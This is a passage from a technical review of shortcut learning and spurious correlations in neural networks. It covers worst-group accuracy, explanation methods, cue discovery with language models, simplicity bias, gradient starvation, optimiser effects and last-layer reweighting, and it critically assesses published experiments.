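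Some groups are hard for reasons unrelated to a cue. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares an ordinary model with one trained to give small groups more weight, which penalises use of the cue. The paper measures how much more probable the second model made the correct labels of the worst group, expressed as a logarithm. This was 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings. The ordinary model's accuracy varied about as much between groups in both datasets, with a standard deviation of 12.65 points for Waterbirds and 11.14 for NICO++. NICO++ therefore has a worst group, but discouraging use of the cue did not help it. In a third dataset, ImageNetBG, the standard deviation was only 0.65 points, so there was no real worst group.

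This matters when researchers use the score to rank training methods. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++.

### Blanking the cue and decoding the object

Core-only accuracy is worst-group accuracy on images in which a neutral filler replaces the cue. It can be misleadingly high, because a model that follows the cue whenever it is present may still do very well without it. It can also be misleadingly low if the model treats the filler as a cue. For example, if 1s appeared with trucks in training, a network that mistakes a black rectangle for a thin 1 may call a car a truck, even though it would recognise the car from the photograph alone.

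Decoded accuracy tests a model's internal features rather than its answers. Kirichenko and colleagues took the features from a network's final convolutional layer and trained a new linear classifier to predict the object from them, using images in which the object and digit were unrelated. They then measured the new classifier's worst-group accuracy. A high score means that the features contain information about the object, but the original model may not use it. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, because extracting it may require a more complicated rule than a linear classifier.

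A classifier may be able to decode the object from a network's features even if the network never learned about the object. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the digit half alone, then trained a new classifier on their features to identify the object in complete images. Its accuracy was 92.5% on 7s and 9s and 92.1% on coats and dresses, but only 61.4% on cars and trucks. Features learned from 0s and 1s evidently respond to other simple outlines too, so a decoded accuracy of 92% on either of the first two datasets would not be evidence that the network had learned the object during training.

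### Can explanations reveal an unknown cue?

All these measures require the experimenter to name the cue first. Developers who don't know what to look for often use post hoc explanations, methods for showing what influenced a trained model's output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested these methods on models with planted cues, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and always indicated one particular class.

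One study tested whether a model used a cue by adding the cue to images that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, then counting how often the model switched to that class. The study called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and cue.

The most familiar explanations are heat maps that highlight the pixels that most influence an output. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps from four methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For hand X-rays with a tag, the spurious models' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, so the methods did highlight the tag. But maps from the normal models, which did not use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dog photographs. A developer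 could easily conclude from such a map that a sound model was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of model on images without a tag, to imitate a developer who has never noticed it. They concluded that the heat maps would not alert such a developer, but their figures are less clear. On hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced different maps for spurious and normal models, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. However, no map could highlight a tag that was not in the image, and two normal models might have differed just as much.

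Their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, is better evidence. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (would definitely not recommend using the model) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
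|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected the spurious model. Those scores measure how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the output, so they help only if someone thinks to include the right concept. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median from 4 to 3, which means people became somewhat more cautious but did not reject the model.

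### Proposing cues and then testing them

Newer methods use language models to suggest possible cues. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did this for text classifiers and then tested each suggestion by intervention:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
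2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by a significant amount.

They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models whose shortcuts researchers had already studied. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The first two steps reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns. The third confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. BERT's nine patterns amount to fewer than nine separate shortcuts, because three of the patterns are versions of "the two sentences share many words" and the rewriting often removed several patterns at once.

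The pattern most strongly associated with a label was a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when this pattern was present, yet neither model passed the test for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. They are right about the general point, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that BERT passed the test for using. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there were probably too few examples to establish an effect.

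On film reviews, the method found no sign that BERT used any of the 13 patterns tested, each a list of words such as "terrible" or "excellent". BERT may still use such words, because a rewrite that keeps a review negative has to express the same opinion with different words, and BERT could rely on those instead.

Both models used all ten patterns found in a collection of toxic and harmless online comments. Six were mentions of demographic groups, which should not by themselves make a comment toxic. But the largest effect, a fall of 66.8 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are part of what makes a comment toxic. The intervention shows that a model uses a pattern, but a person must decide whether that pattern is spurious.

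In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for unknown cues in sound recordings. They chose five target sounds and paired each with a companion sound that often occurs with it, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that included the companion and another on target clips without it. Their method finds the moments in a clip that most affect the classifier's output and has six audio-language models describe them. A language model then looks for recurring descriptions, and the method keeps those that at least three of the six support.

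The scores below are the average of accuracy on the target sound and accuracy on all other sounds.

| Target and companion | Trained with companion: tested with / without | Trained without companion: tested with / without | Description of the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 | "Laughter" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 | None |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 | "Continuous sound" |
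| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 | "Speaking" |

Bolaños and colleagues counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier trained with the companion did significantly worse when tested without it. This was true of every pair except dog and clock. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, but it identified the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound.

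The clips with and without the companion sound are different recordings, so they differ in more than that sound. The classifier trained without wind also did better on bird clips that contained it, by 0.083. Those clips were evidently easier, which could explain about half of the other classifier's 0.176 drop. For applause, the classifier trained without laughter did worse on clips with laughter, so the 0.075 drop probably understates how much the other classifier relies on laughter.

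The researchers report no false alarms, but their scoring was lenient. For a classifier with no shortcut, they counted the method as successful if its list included the target sound, whatever else was on it. The list for the applause classifier trained without laughter also included "beep" and "explosion". The researchers traced the beeps to music that had been cut off abruptly and the explosions to the audio-language models misidentifying applause. A developer without the researchers' knowledge of the clips would have had to investigate both.

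## Why does training favour the simpler cue?

When two attributes both predict the label, a network usually relies on the one with the simpler rule, a tendency called simplicity bias. A simple rule lowers the loss early in training, and the remaining errors are then too small for the network to learn much else from them. Much of the evidence comes from Shah and colleagues, who controlled both how simple each attribute was and how well it predicted the label. Later studies found further causes, and some failures that look like simplicity bias do not involve a cue at all.

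### One cut-off against many

Shah and colleagues defined simplicity by the decision boundary, the line or surface where a classifier's answer changes. An attribute is simpler if its boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the attribute allows. In their lists of numbers, a "linear" number needs one cut-off, while a "k-slab" number, whose classes alternate across k bands, needs k − 1 cut-offs.

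They proved a theorem about a stripped-down dataset in which each example is a list of d numbers. The first number is linear, the second has three slabs, and the rest are random noise. The network has one layer of k hidden units:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that unit j gives to the number xᵢ, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each output weight vⱼ keeps its random starting value of 1/√k or −1/√k, while gradient descent adjusts the other weights. After a few steps, with high probability,

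|w₁ⱼ| = (2/√k)(1 − c/√(log d)) + O(1/(√(dk) log d))

|w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) log d))

where c is a constant and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The weight on the linear number is larger than the weight on the slab number by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 when d is 10,000. The slab weight has barely moved from its random starting value, yet the network classifies new examples almost perfectly.

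The value 2/√k explains why training stops there. The theorem uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero once the score reaches 1 on the correct side. For a positive example, about half of the k units respond to the linear number, and each adds (1/√k) × (2/√k) = 2/k to the score, for a total of about 1. The linear number alone therefore brings the loss almost to zero, leaving gradient descent little to correct.

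Experiments with larger networks and more slab numbers gave the same result. In one, each example had one linear number and 249 slab numbers, all of which determined the label. Scrambling the 249 slab numbers had no effect on a network with 2,000 hidden units, while scrambling the linear number reduced its accuracy to chance. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear number reached 100% accuracy, so the network was capable of using the slabs.

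On MNIST-CIFAR, the researchers tested four standard image networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. All four classified the images perfectly from the digit, and scrambling the photographs made no difference. Yet GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs to learn from. (*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes that networks ignore the photographs, based on an analysis of their top-ranked spectral components.)

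In the image experiment, the digit was the better predictor (100% against 95.4%) as well as the simpler one, so the result does not separate simplicity from accuracy. Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments does. They blurred the linear number so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and combined it with seven-slab numbers that predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear number. They scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, although the same networks scored 100% when trained on the slabs alone. Their training accuracy on the combined data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear number alone would allow, so they had evidently memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the slabs.

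A similar pattern appears in images that differ mainly in texture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks learned from a few low-frequency cues (broad, smooth patterns), although the many fine-detail cues predicted the label better. The networks could learn the fine detail when the broad patterns were unavailable.

### How a learned cue weakens the training signal

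Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explained how learning one attribute can prevent a network from learning another. Their account applies to the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers. With two classes this is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the logit, the network's score in favour of the correct class. Its slope has the size

1 / (1 + eᵐ).

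This is the error signal, because gradient descent multiplies every change to the network's parameters by it. On a Dominoes dataset in which the digit always matches the label, training would proceed as follows:

1. The untrained network has no opinion, so m is about 0 and the error signal is 0.5 on every image.
2. The network learns the digit quickly, because a simple rule is enough.
3. The digit alone raises m to 5. The error signal falls to 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007.
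4. Every image now changes the parameters about 75 times less than it did at the start. This includes the parameters that would have to change for the network to recognise cars and trucks.

A simplified calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the logit is the sum of a contribution from the cue and one from the object. Both grow in proportion to the error signal, but the cue's contribution grows ten times as fast. In the first row of the table, training stops when the logit reaches 5.

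| Training | Cue's contribution | Object's contribution | Probability of the correct class with the cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and object | 4.55 | 0.45 | 61% |
| Cue and object, ten times as long | 6.66 | 0.67 | 66% |
| Object only, same time as first row | none | 2.51 | 93% |
| Object only, ten times as long | none | 4.90 | 99% |

The object is equally easy to learn in all four rows. The cue's presence alone keeps the object's contribution low, and training for longer barely raises it.

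Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by the trained model's response to each attribute. If sᵢ is the strength of attribute i in the data and zⱼ* is the trained model's response to attribute j, then attribute i starves attribute j when

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0.

One attribute starves another if making it stronger makes the model respond less to the other. There is a proof that the stronger of two attributes starves the weaker if the two are coupled, which means roughly that the same examples contain both. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is a linear function of its parameters.

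They also showed the effect in a small network trained to separate two curved groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and common forms of regularisation did not bring the curved boundary back.

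If large logits cause starvation, penalising them should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, with colours that mostly indicated the wrong label in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. It allowed the network to learn the digit's shape as well as its colour, as the theory predicts. The penalised network still followed colour when the images contained nothing else, as the ordinary network did. The experiment is imperfect evidence, because an ordinary network had reason to follow colour even without starvation. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled 25% of the images, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, while colour predicted about 85%. They also used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty.

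### Why a few exceptions are not enough

The digit in the four-step example is always right. If the correlation strength is 95%, a network that uses only the digit has to stay less confident, because high confidence would cause a large loss on the 5% of images where the digit is wrong. Its loss is lowest at a logit of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The error signal is then 0.05 on the images that fit the pattern and 0.95 on the exceptions. The contributions from these two groups cancel out for the digit but add up for the object, which matches the label in both groups. The average signal for the object is 0.095, 14 times as strong as at a logit of 5, so the network should go on learning the object. But half of that signal comes from the exceptions, and a network that memorises them loses that half and can then become more confident in the digit.

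Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why models use an imperfect cue even when the core feature determines the label. To exclude the usual explanations, they chose tasks in which a linear rule based on the core feature classified every example correctly, so a linear classifier could ignore the cue without losing accuracy. The cue had only two values, such as green and yellow ground, and did not always match the label. They found two reasons why the classifier uses the cue anyway.

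One concerns the size of the weights. Given enough time, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In digit and object images, Nagarajan and colleagues found that these weights have to grow as the number of examples grows, perhaps because larger collections contain more hard cases. Fitting every example from the core feature requires weights of total size ‖w_all‖. It takes much less, ‖w_min‖, to fit only the few examples where the cue is wrong. Using the cue for the majority and the core feature mainly for the exceptions therefore requires smaller weights overall. If r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, the weight on the cue satisfies

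1 − 2√r ≤ w_cue ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the cue's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then changes the score by at least 1.6, so a score of 1 falls to −0.6 or lower and the answer becomes wrong. If r is 0.8, meaning the exceptions are almost as hard to fit as the whole collection, the weight is at most 0.25 and the same reversal leaves a score of at least 0.5. This may partly explain why networks do badly on Waterbirds, where few training images break the pattern.

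The other reason is that early training steps increase the model's reliance on the cue, and later steps reduce it slowly. At first, every example has an error signal of the same size. If the cue matches the label in a fraction p of examples, its weight therefore rises in proportion to p − (1 − p), which is 0.9 when p is 95%. Later steps can undo this, but by then the error signals are small. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the cue's share of the score can shrink as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the share requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

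They isolated this second effect by copying images. In the control set, every picture appeared once with a matching cue and once with a conflicting one. They then duplicated the matching versions until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. The copies added no new pictures, so they did not change which examples were hard to fit, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue, for both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

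### Colour before shape

Simplicity should matter most when all the cues predict equally well. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with pictures of simple objects that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In training, all four attributes matched the label perfectly, so one class might contain only small red squares at one angle. In the test, the attributes varied independently, so the network's answers showed which attribute it relied on.

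The researchers trained three kinds of network ten times each, and in every run the network relied most on colour. The fully connected network and the vision transformer used colour almost exclusively, while the convolutional network also relied a little on size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these three cues explained all of the networks' accuracy on the training pattern, so the networks were probably also using something the researchers had not labelled.

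Colour and shape are hard to compare by counting straight pieces, so Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network of a given type that could learn each attribute with less than 1% training error. The smallest network had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The convolutional network preferred the attributes in the same order.

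They explain the preference by counting solutions. Theoretical work suggests that the probability of a randomly chosen set of parameters producing a function f is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Simple functions would then occupy far more of the parameter space, and training would be more likely to end at one. In support, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that followed shape, size or orientation, disturbed their parameters and trained them again on data in which all the attributes matched. With large enough disturbances, the networks switched to colour. Networks that started with colour kept it even after large disturbances. But shape withstood disturbance better than size did, which is the reverse of their order in the complexity estimates.

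Counting solutions and gradient starvation are different explanations, and both could contribute. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* cites research in which gradient-free optimisers also favoured simple solutions, which starvation cannot explain. But counting solutions doesn't explain why models trained with one gradient-based optimiser rely on a cue more than models trained with another.

Researchers also do not agree on what "simple" means. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that their definitions, which include smoothness and the number of linear regions in a network's output, are not equivalent. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur often, and that these merely tend to be simple. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term "gradient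 starvation" for an effect of frequency, in which attributes present in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones. Dominoes cannot show whether networks favour simplicity or frequency, because the digit is both the simpler pattern and the one that recurs more exactly. Handwritten 0s look much more alike than photographs of cars do.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. To send someone the labels of N images they already have, one could send a rule and then whatever corrections the rule needs. The total length in bits is

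L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the length of the rule and p(y | x) is the probability the rule gives to the correct label y of image x. The rule costs the same however many images there are, while the corrections grow with N. A simple, unreliable rule is therefore cheapest for a small dataset, and a complicated, accurate one for a large dataset. The switch comes at

N = (extra bits for the complicated rule) / (bits it saves per image).

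Suppose a rule for recognising the object is always right but takes 4,000 more bits to describe than a rule for the cue. The number of bits the object rule saves per image depends on how often the cue is wrong.

| Correlation strength | Bits saved per image | Images needed before the object rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | about 4,900 |
| 95% | 0.286 | about 14,000 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 49,500 |
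| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last row agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore the photograph when the digit is always right. Their experiment with the 95% accurate number is harder to interpret, because the account can explain it only if describing the slabs would have taken more bits than using them would have saved on that many examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to classify coloured digits as below 5 or not. When colour matched the label 75% of the time and shape always did, networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on shape.

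In a second test, more data had the opposite effect. Shape now predicted only 85% of the labels. Colour alone did not predict the label, because its meaning was reversed in half of the images, but a pattern of pixels along the edge indicated which meaning applied. To use colour this way, a network had to memorise 100 such patterns. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on shape, while those trained on more data relied on the edge patterns, which would fail on images from a new source. Although more data removes simple spurious mechanisms, it can therefore introduce complicated ones.

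Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the prediction, but only for small networks with two hidden layers and very simple images. The prediction is also not fully independent, because the researchers estimated the length of each rule by training the same kind of network on one attribute at a time and measuring how quickly it learned. They showed that these separately measured learning speeds predict which attribute a network will use when several would work, but they did not show what makes an attribute quick to learn.

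### Does the optimiser matter?

Shah and colleagues trained most of their networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient on a small batch of examples. Adam, another common optimiser, divides each change by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. With Adam, parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones, which should help a network learn an object whose training signal is weak.

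In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent leads a small network to use one coordinate on a simple two-dimensional task, whereas a simplified version of Adam leads it to use both. They then trained larger networks on Dominoes images of cars and trucks with a correlation strength of 95%.

| Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.81% | 14.17% |
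| Worst-group accuracy with the digit blacked out | 1.66% | 20.63% |
| Decoded accuracy | 71.04% | 84.66% |

Adam did better on every measure, but its worst-group accuracy of 14.17% is still far below the 50% that guessing would give. The Adam-trained network followed the digit on most images in that group. The decoded accuracies are much higher because they measure only the internal features.

Other results contradict the idea that Adam is generally safer. Switching to Adam made no difference in Pezeshki and colleagues' task with the two curved groups. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a case where SGD did better than both Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Muon adjusts each matrix of weights by the same amount in every direction in which its gradient points. In theory, this makes a network learn all the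 attributes at once, whereas SGD makes it learn the strongest first.

Researchers trained networks on handwritten digits, each with one extra bright pixel whose position indicated the label. Networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon. When the shape and pixel indicated different labels, the SGD networks more often classified by shape, while the Muon networks more often classified by the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than SGD instead.

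This result also complicates the usual account of simplicity bias. A rule that checks one pixel per class is about as simple as a rule can be, yet SGD favoured the digit's shape, which covers many more pixels. SGD may therefore favour the attribute with the strongest signal in the input. In Dominoes the digit is both simple and prominent, so the usual experiments would not distinguish a preference for simplicity from a preference for strong signals.

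### When simplicity bias helps

Simplicity bias is also one of the standard explanations for why large networks generalise. A network with millions of parameters can memorise its training set, even with random labels, but it usually finds a rule that works on new examples from the same source. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation contributes to this, because failing to learn weaker attributes protects the network from overfitting when the strongest ones are reliable. In Marty and colleagues' second test, for example, the networks used the valid attribute only as long as the spurious one was too complicated to learn.

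Dragutinović and colleagues trained a network to translate four numbers from seven input codes into seven output formats, but showed it only 14 of the 49 combinations of code and format. When trained with SGD, the network learned one shared representation of the numbers and translated the other 35 combinations correctly. It fitted the training combinations just as well with a simplified version of Muon, but memorised each one separately and failed on the rest.

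Weakening the bias therefore does not always help. The bias can reduce accuracy even on ordinary test data, as in Shah and colleagues' 95% experiment, but it can also improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, as in the translation task. Its effect depends on whether the simplest rule that fits the training data is the intended one.

### Failures without a cue

A network can also fail on new backgrounds even if the background never predicted the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Contamination* for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In their data, the core features completely determine the label, and the background features are independent of it.

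Suppose that photographs of cows and camels are equally likely to be taken in bright sunshine, so sunshine does not help to tell the animals apart. During training, some hidden units come to respond mainly to cows. A ReLU unit's weights change only on examples that activate it, so a "cow" unit learns from whatever its cow photographs contain, including sunshine. The camel photographs would cancel this out, but few activate the unit.

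The average push on the unit's weight for a background feature z is proportional to

E[(1 if cow, −1 if camel) × (1 if the unit is active, 0 if not) × z].

If cows and camels are equally common, z averages 0.5, and the ReLU unit responds to 95% of cows and 5% of camels, the push toward the background cue is ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.225. In a linear network every example counts, so the two classes cancel and the push is zero, but the ReLU unit ends up responding to cows plus sunshine. On a dark day, its input may be too low to activate it even when a cow is present, so the network loses that unit's evidence for the cow. Zhang and colleagues proved that the training loss in such a network approaches zero while the loss on shifted backgrounds stays high.

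Zhang and colleagues' evidence from larger networks is less conclusive. They trained "student" networks to reproduce the internal features of CLIP and other pretrained models that cope well with unfamiliar images. The students did about as well as their teachers on familiar data. On unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the gap between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they did worse still on camera-trap photographs. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this, because such correlations should affect teacher and student equally. But a student learns only from the training images. If nearly all the cows in those images stand on grass, the student could learn to reproduce the teacher's "cow" features from the grass, even if the teacher derived them from the cow.

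Feature contamination may still explain some of the puzzling controls in earlier experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without landscapes, and Lubana and colleagues trained one without garments. Both networks did badly when these appeared, although neither could have learned them as cues. Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar effect in classifying cats and dogs. When most training images of both animals had a blue tint and all the test images had a green one, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attribute this to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, so a cue that looks unrelated to the label may still be correlated with it.

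The pattern of errors can help distinguish the two problems. A network that uses grass as a cue should call a camel on grass a cow, and do better when the camel is on sand. If the background only weakens the network's response to the animal, its wrong answers should not consistently be the class usually seen on that background.

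## Does a model that follows the cue still learn the object?

Shah and colleagues concluded from their scrambling test that networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR did not use the photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues replied that a network's internal features often carry information about the object even when its outputs depend only on the cue. Their evidence is good when the cue is wrong in at least a few training images. When the cue is always right and the object is hard to recognise, the evidence mostly supports Shah and colleagues.

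The disagreement matters in practice because a network that has learned the object may need only a small repair. Most of a classifier's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose one feature is +1 for a handwritten 1 and −1 for a 0, and another is +1 for a truck and −1 for a car. If the last layer gives them weights of 5 and 0.5, a truck paired with a 0 scores −5 + 0.5 = −4.5, so the network classifies it as a car. Changing the weights to 0 and 1 would correct every such mistake. If no feature responded to the vehicle, changing the last layer's weights would not help.

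### Decoding the object from Dominoes images

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, from random weights on each of their three Dominoes pairings, using SGD for 500 passes through the data. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. When it matched in 99% or 95% of them, the networks did much better on images with a misleading digit, and better still when a black rectangle replaced the digit. So these networks had learned the object, although the digit still caused some of their mistakes.

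The researchers then measured decoded accuracy by fitting a new linear classifier to each network's features. They also trained other networks on the objects alone, which gave the best accuracy one could expect. The table also includes the control described earlier, a network trained only on the digit half.

| Object | Control, trained on digits alone | Decoded accuracy at 100% | Decoded accuracy at 99% and 95% |
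|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | About 99% | Above the control, near the best possible |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | Similar to the control | Above the control, near the best possible |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | Similar to the control | Above the control, near the best possible |

At 99% and 95% correlation, the control rules out that the new classifier was only reusing features the network had learned from the digits. At 100%, it rules this out only for 7s and 9s. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the object can be decoded accurately if the correlation is below 100% or the objects are easier to tell apart than cars and trucks. This is correct about decoding, but at 100% the score on coats and dresses only matches the control, so it is no evidence that the network had learned anything about clothing. For cars and trucks, the decoded accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from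 guessing. Shah and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds on the dataset they built, in which the digit always predicted the label.

One exception in a hundred images makes a surprisingly large difference, possibly because exceptions keep the error signal from shrinking towards zero until the network memorises them or learns the object. For a cue that is right 99% of the time, the calculation used earlier for 95% gives an average signal for the object of 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02.

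### Birds without backgrounds

The results on Waterbirds were more surprising. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on versions of the dataset with different correlation strengths. They tested each trained model on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training birds on their usual background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
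|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.6% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. Its accuracy on the worst group of ordinary images was below chance, yet it classified birds on a grey background about as well as a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds. A network trained only on birds against grey was barely more accurate, at 95.5%.

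This test used the network's original last layer, so the bird must have already influenced its outputs. The researchers found that the network's score for an image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the bird alone scores +2 and a misleading background alone scores −3, the image scores about −1 and the network gets it wrong, even though it would classify the bird alone correctly. In MNIST-CIFAR, by contrast, scrambling the photographs left the distribution of scores almost unchanged.

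They also reversed the task, training the network to classify the background with the bird as the cue. After training with a 100% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. These results are close to those for the original task, which suggests that neither attribute is much easier for this network to use. Waterbirds is therefore a milder test of simplicity bias than images that join a digit to a truck.

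The test is also milder because Kirichenko and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network may have learned to recognise birds there, so the 94.6% does not show that a network can learn this from images in which the background always gives the answer. They report that pretraining made a dramatic difference on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images.

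It is less clear how much the network learned from Waterbirds itself. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a new last layer on the ImageNet features alone performed poorly. But *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) found that further training on Waterbirds improved the worst-group accuracy of a refitted last layer by only 1.81 percentage points. Some of the disagreement may come from the second paper's more lenient measure, which divided the test images into two groups by background instead of four by background and bird. A higher score for all birds over land could therefore hide a low score on waterbirds over land.

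### Refitting the last layer

If the features contain the object, new weights in the last layer may be enough to make the network use it. Kirichenko and colleagues called this method deep feature reweighting. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way. This step needs no information about the cue.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
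3. Assemble a small set with equal numbers of images from every group, so that the cue no longer predicts the label.
4. Compute the frozen network's features for these images, and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights drives many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

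The penalty matters because the new layer has many weights and few examples. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, while the smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced set drawn from it can contain at most 532. Fitting the layer takes little computation because the features do not change.

The researchers tested the method on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to tell whether someone is blond. Gender is the cue in CelebA, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The researchers tried three ways of dividing the data between the two stages. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after refitting.

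| Images used to train the network | Images used to refit the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | Validation images | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| All training images | Training images | 74.9% → 90.2% | 46.9% → 80.7% |
| Training images without minority groups | Training images, including minority groups | 31.9% → 89.9% | 21.7% → 89.0% |

These scores are close to those of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the group where it performs worst. Two earlier papers reported 91.4% and 87.1% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, and 88.9% and 86.9% on CelebA.

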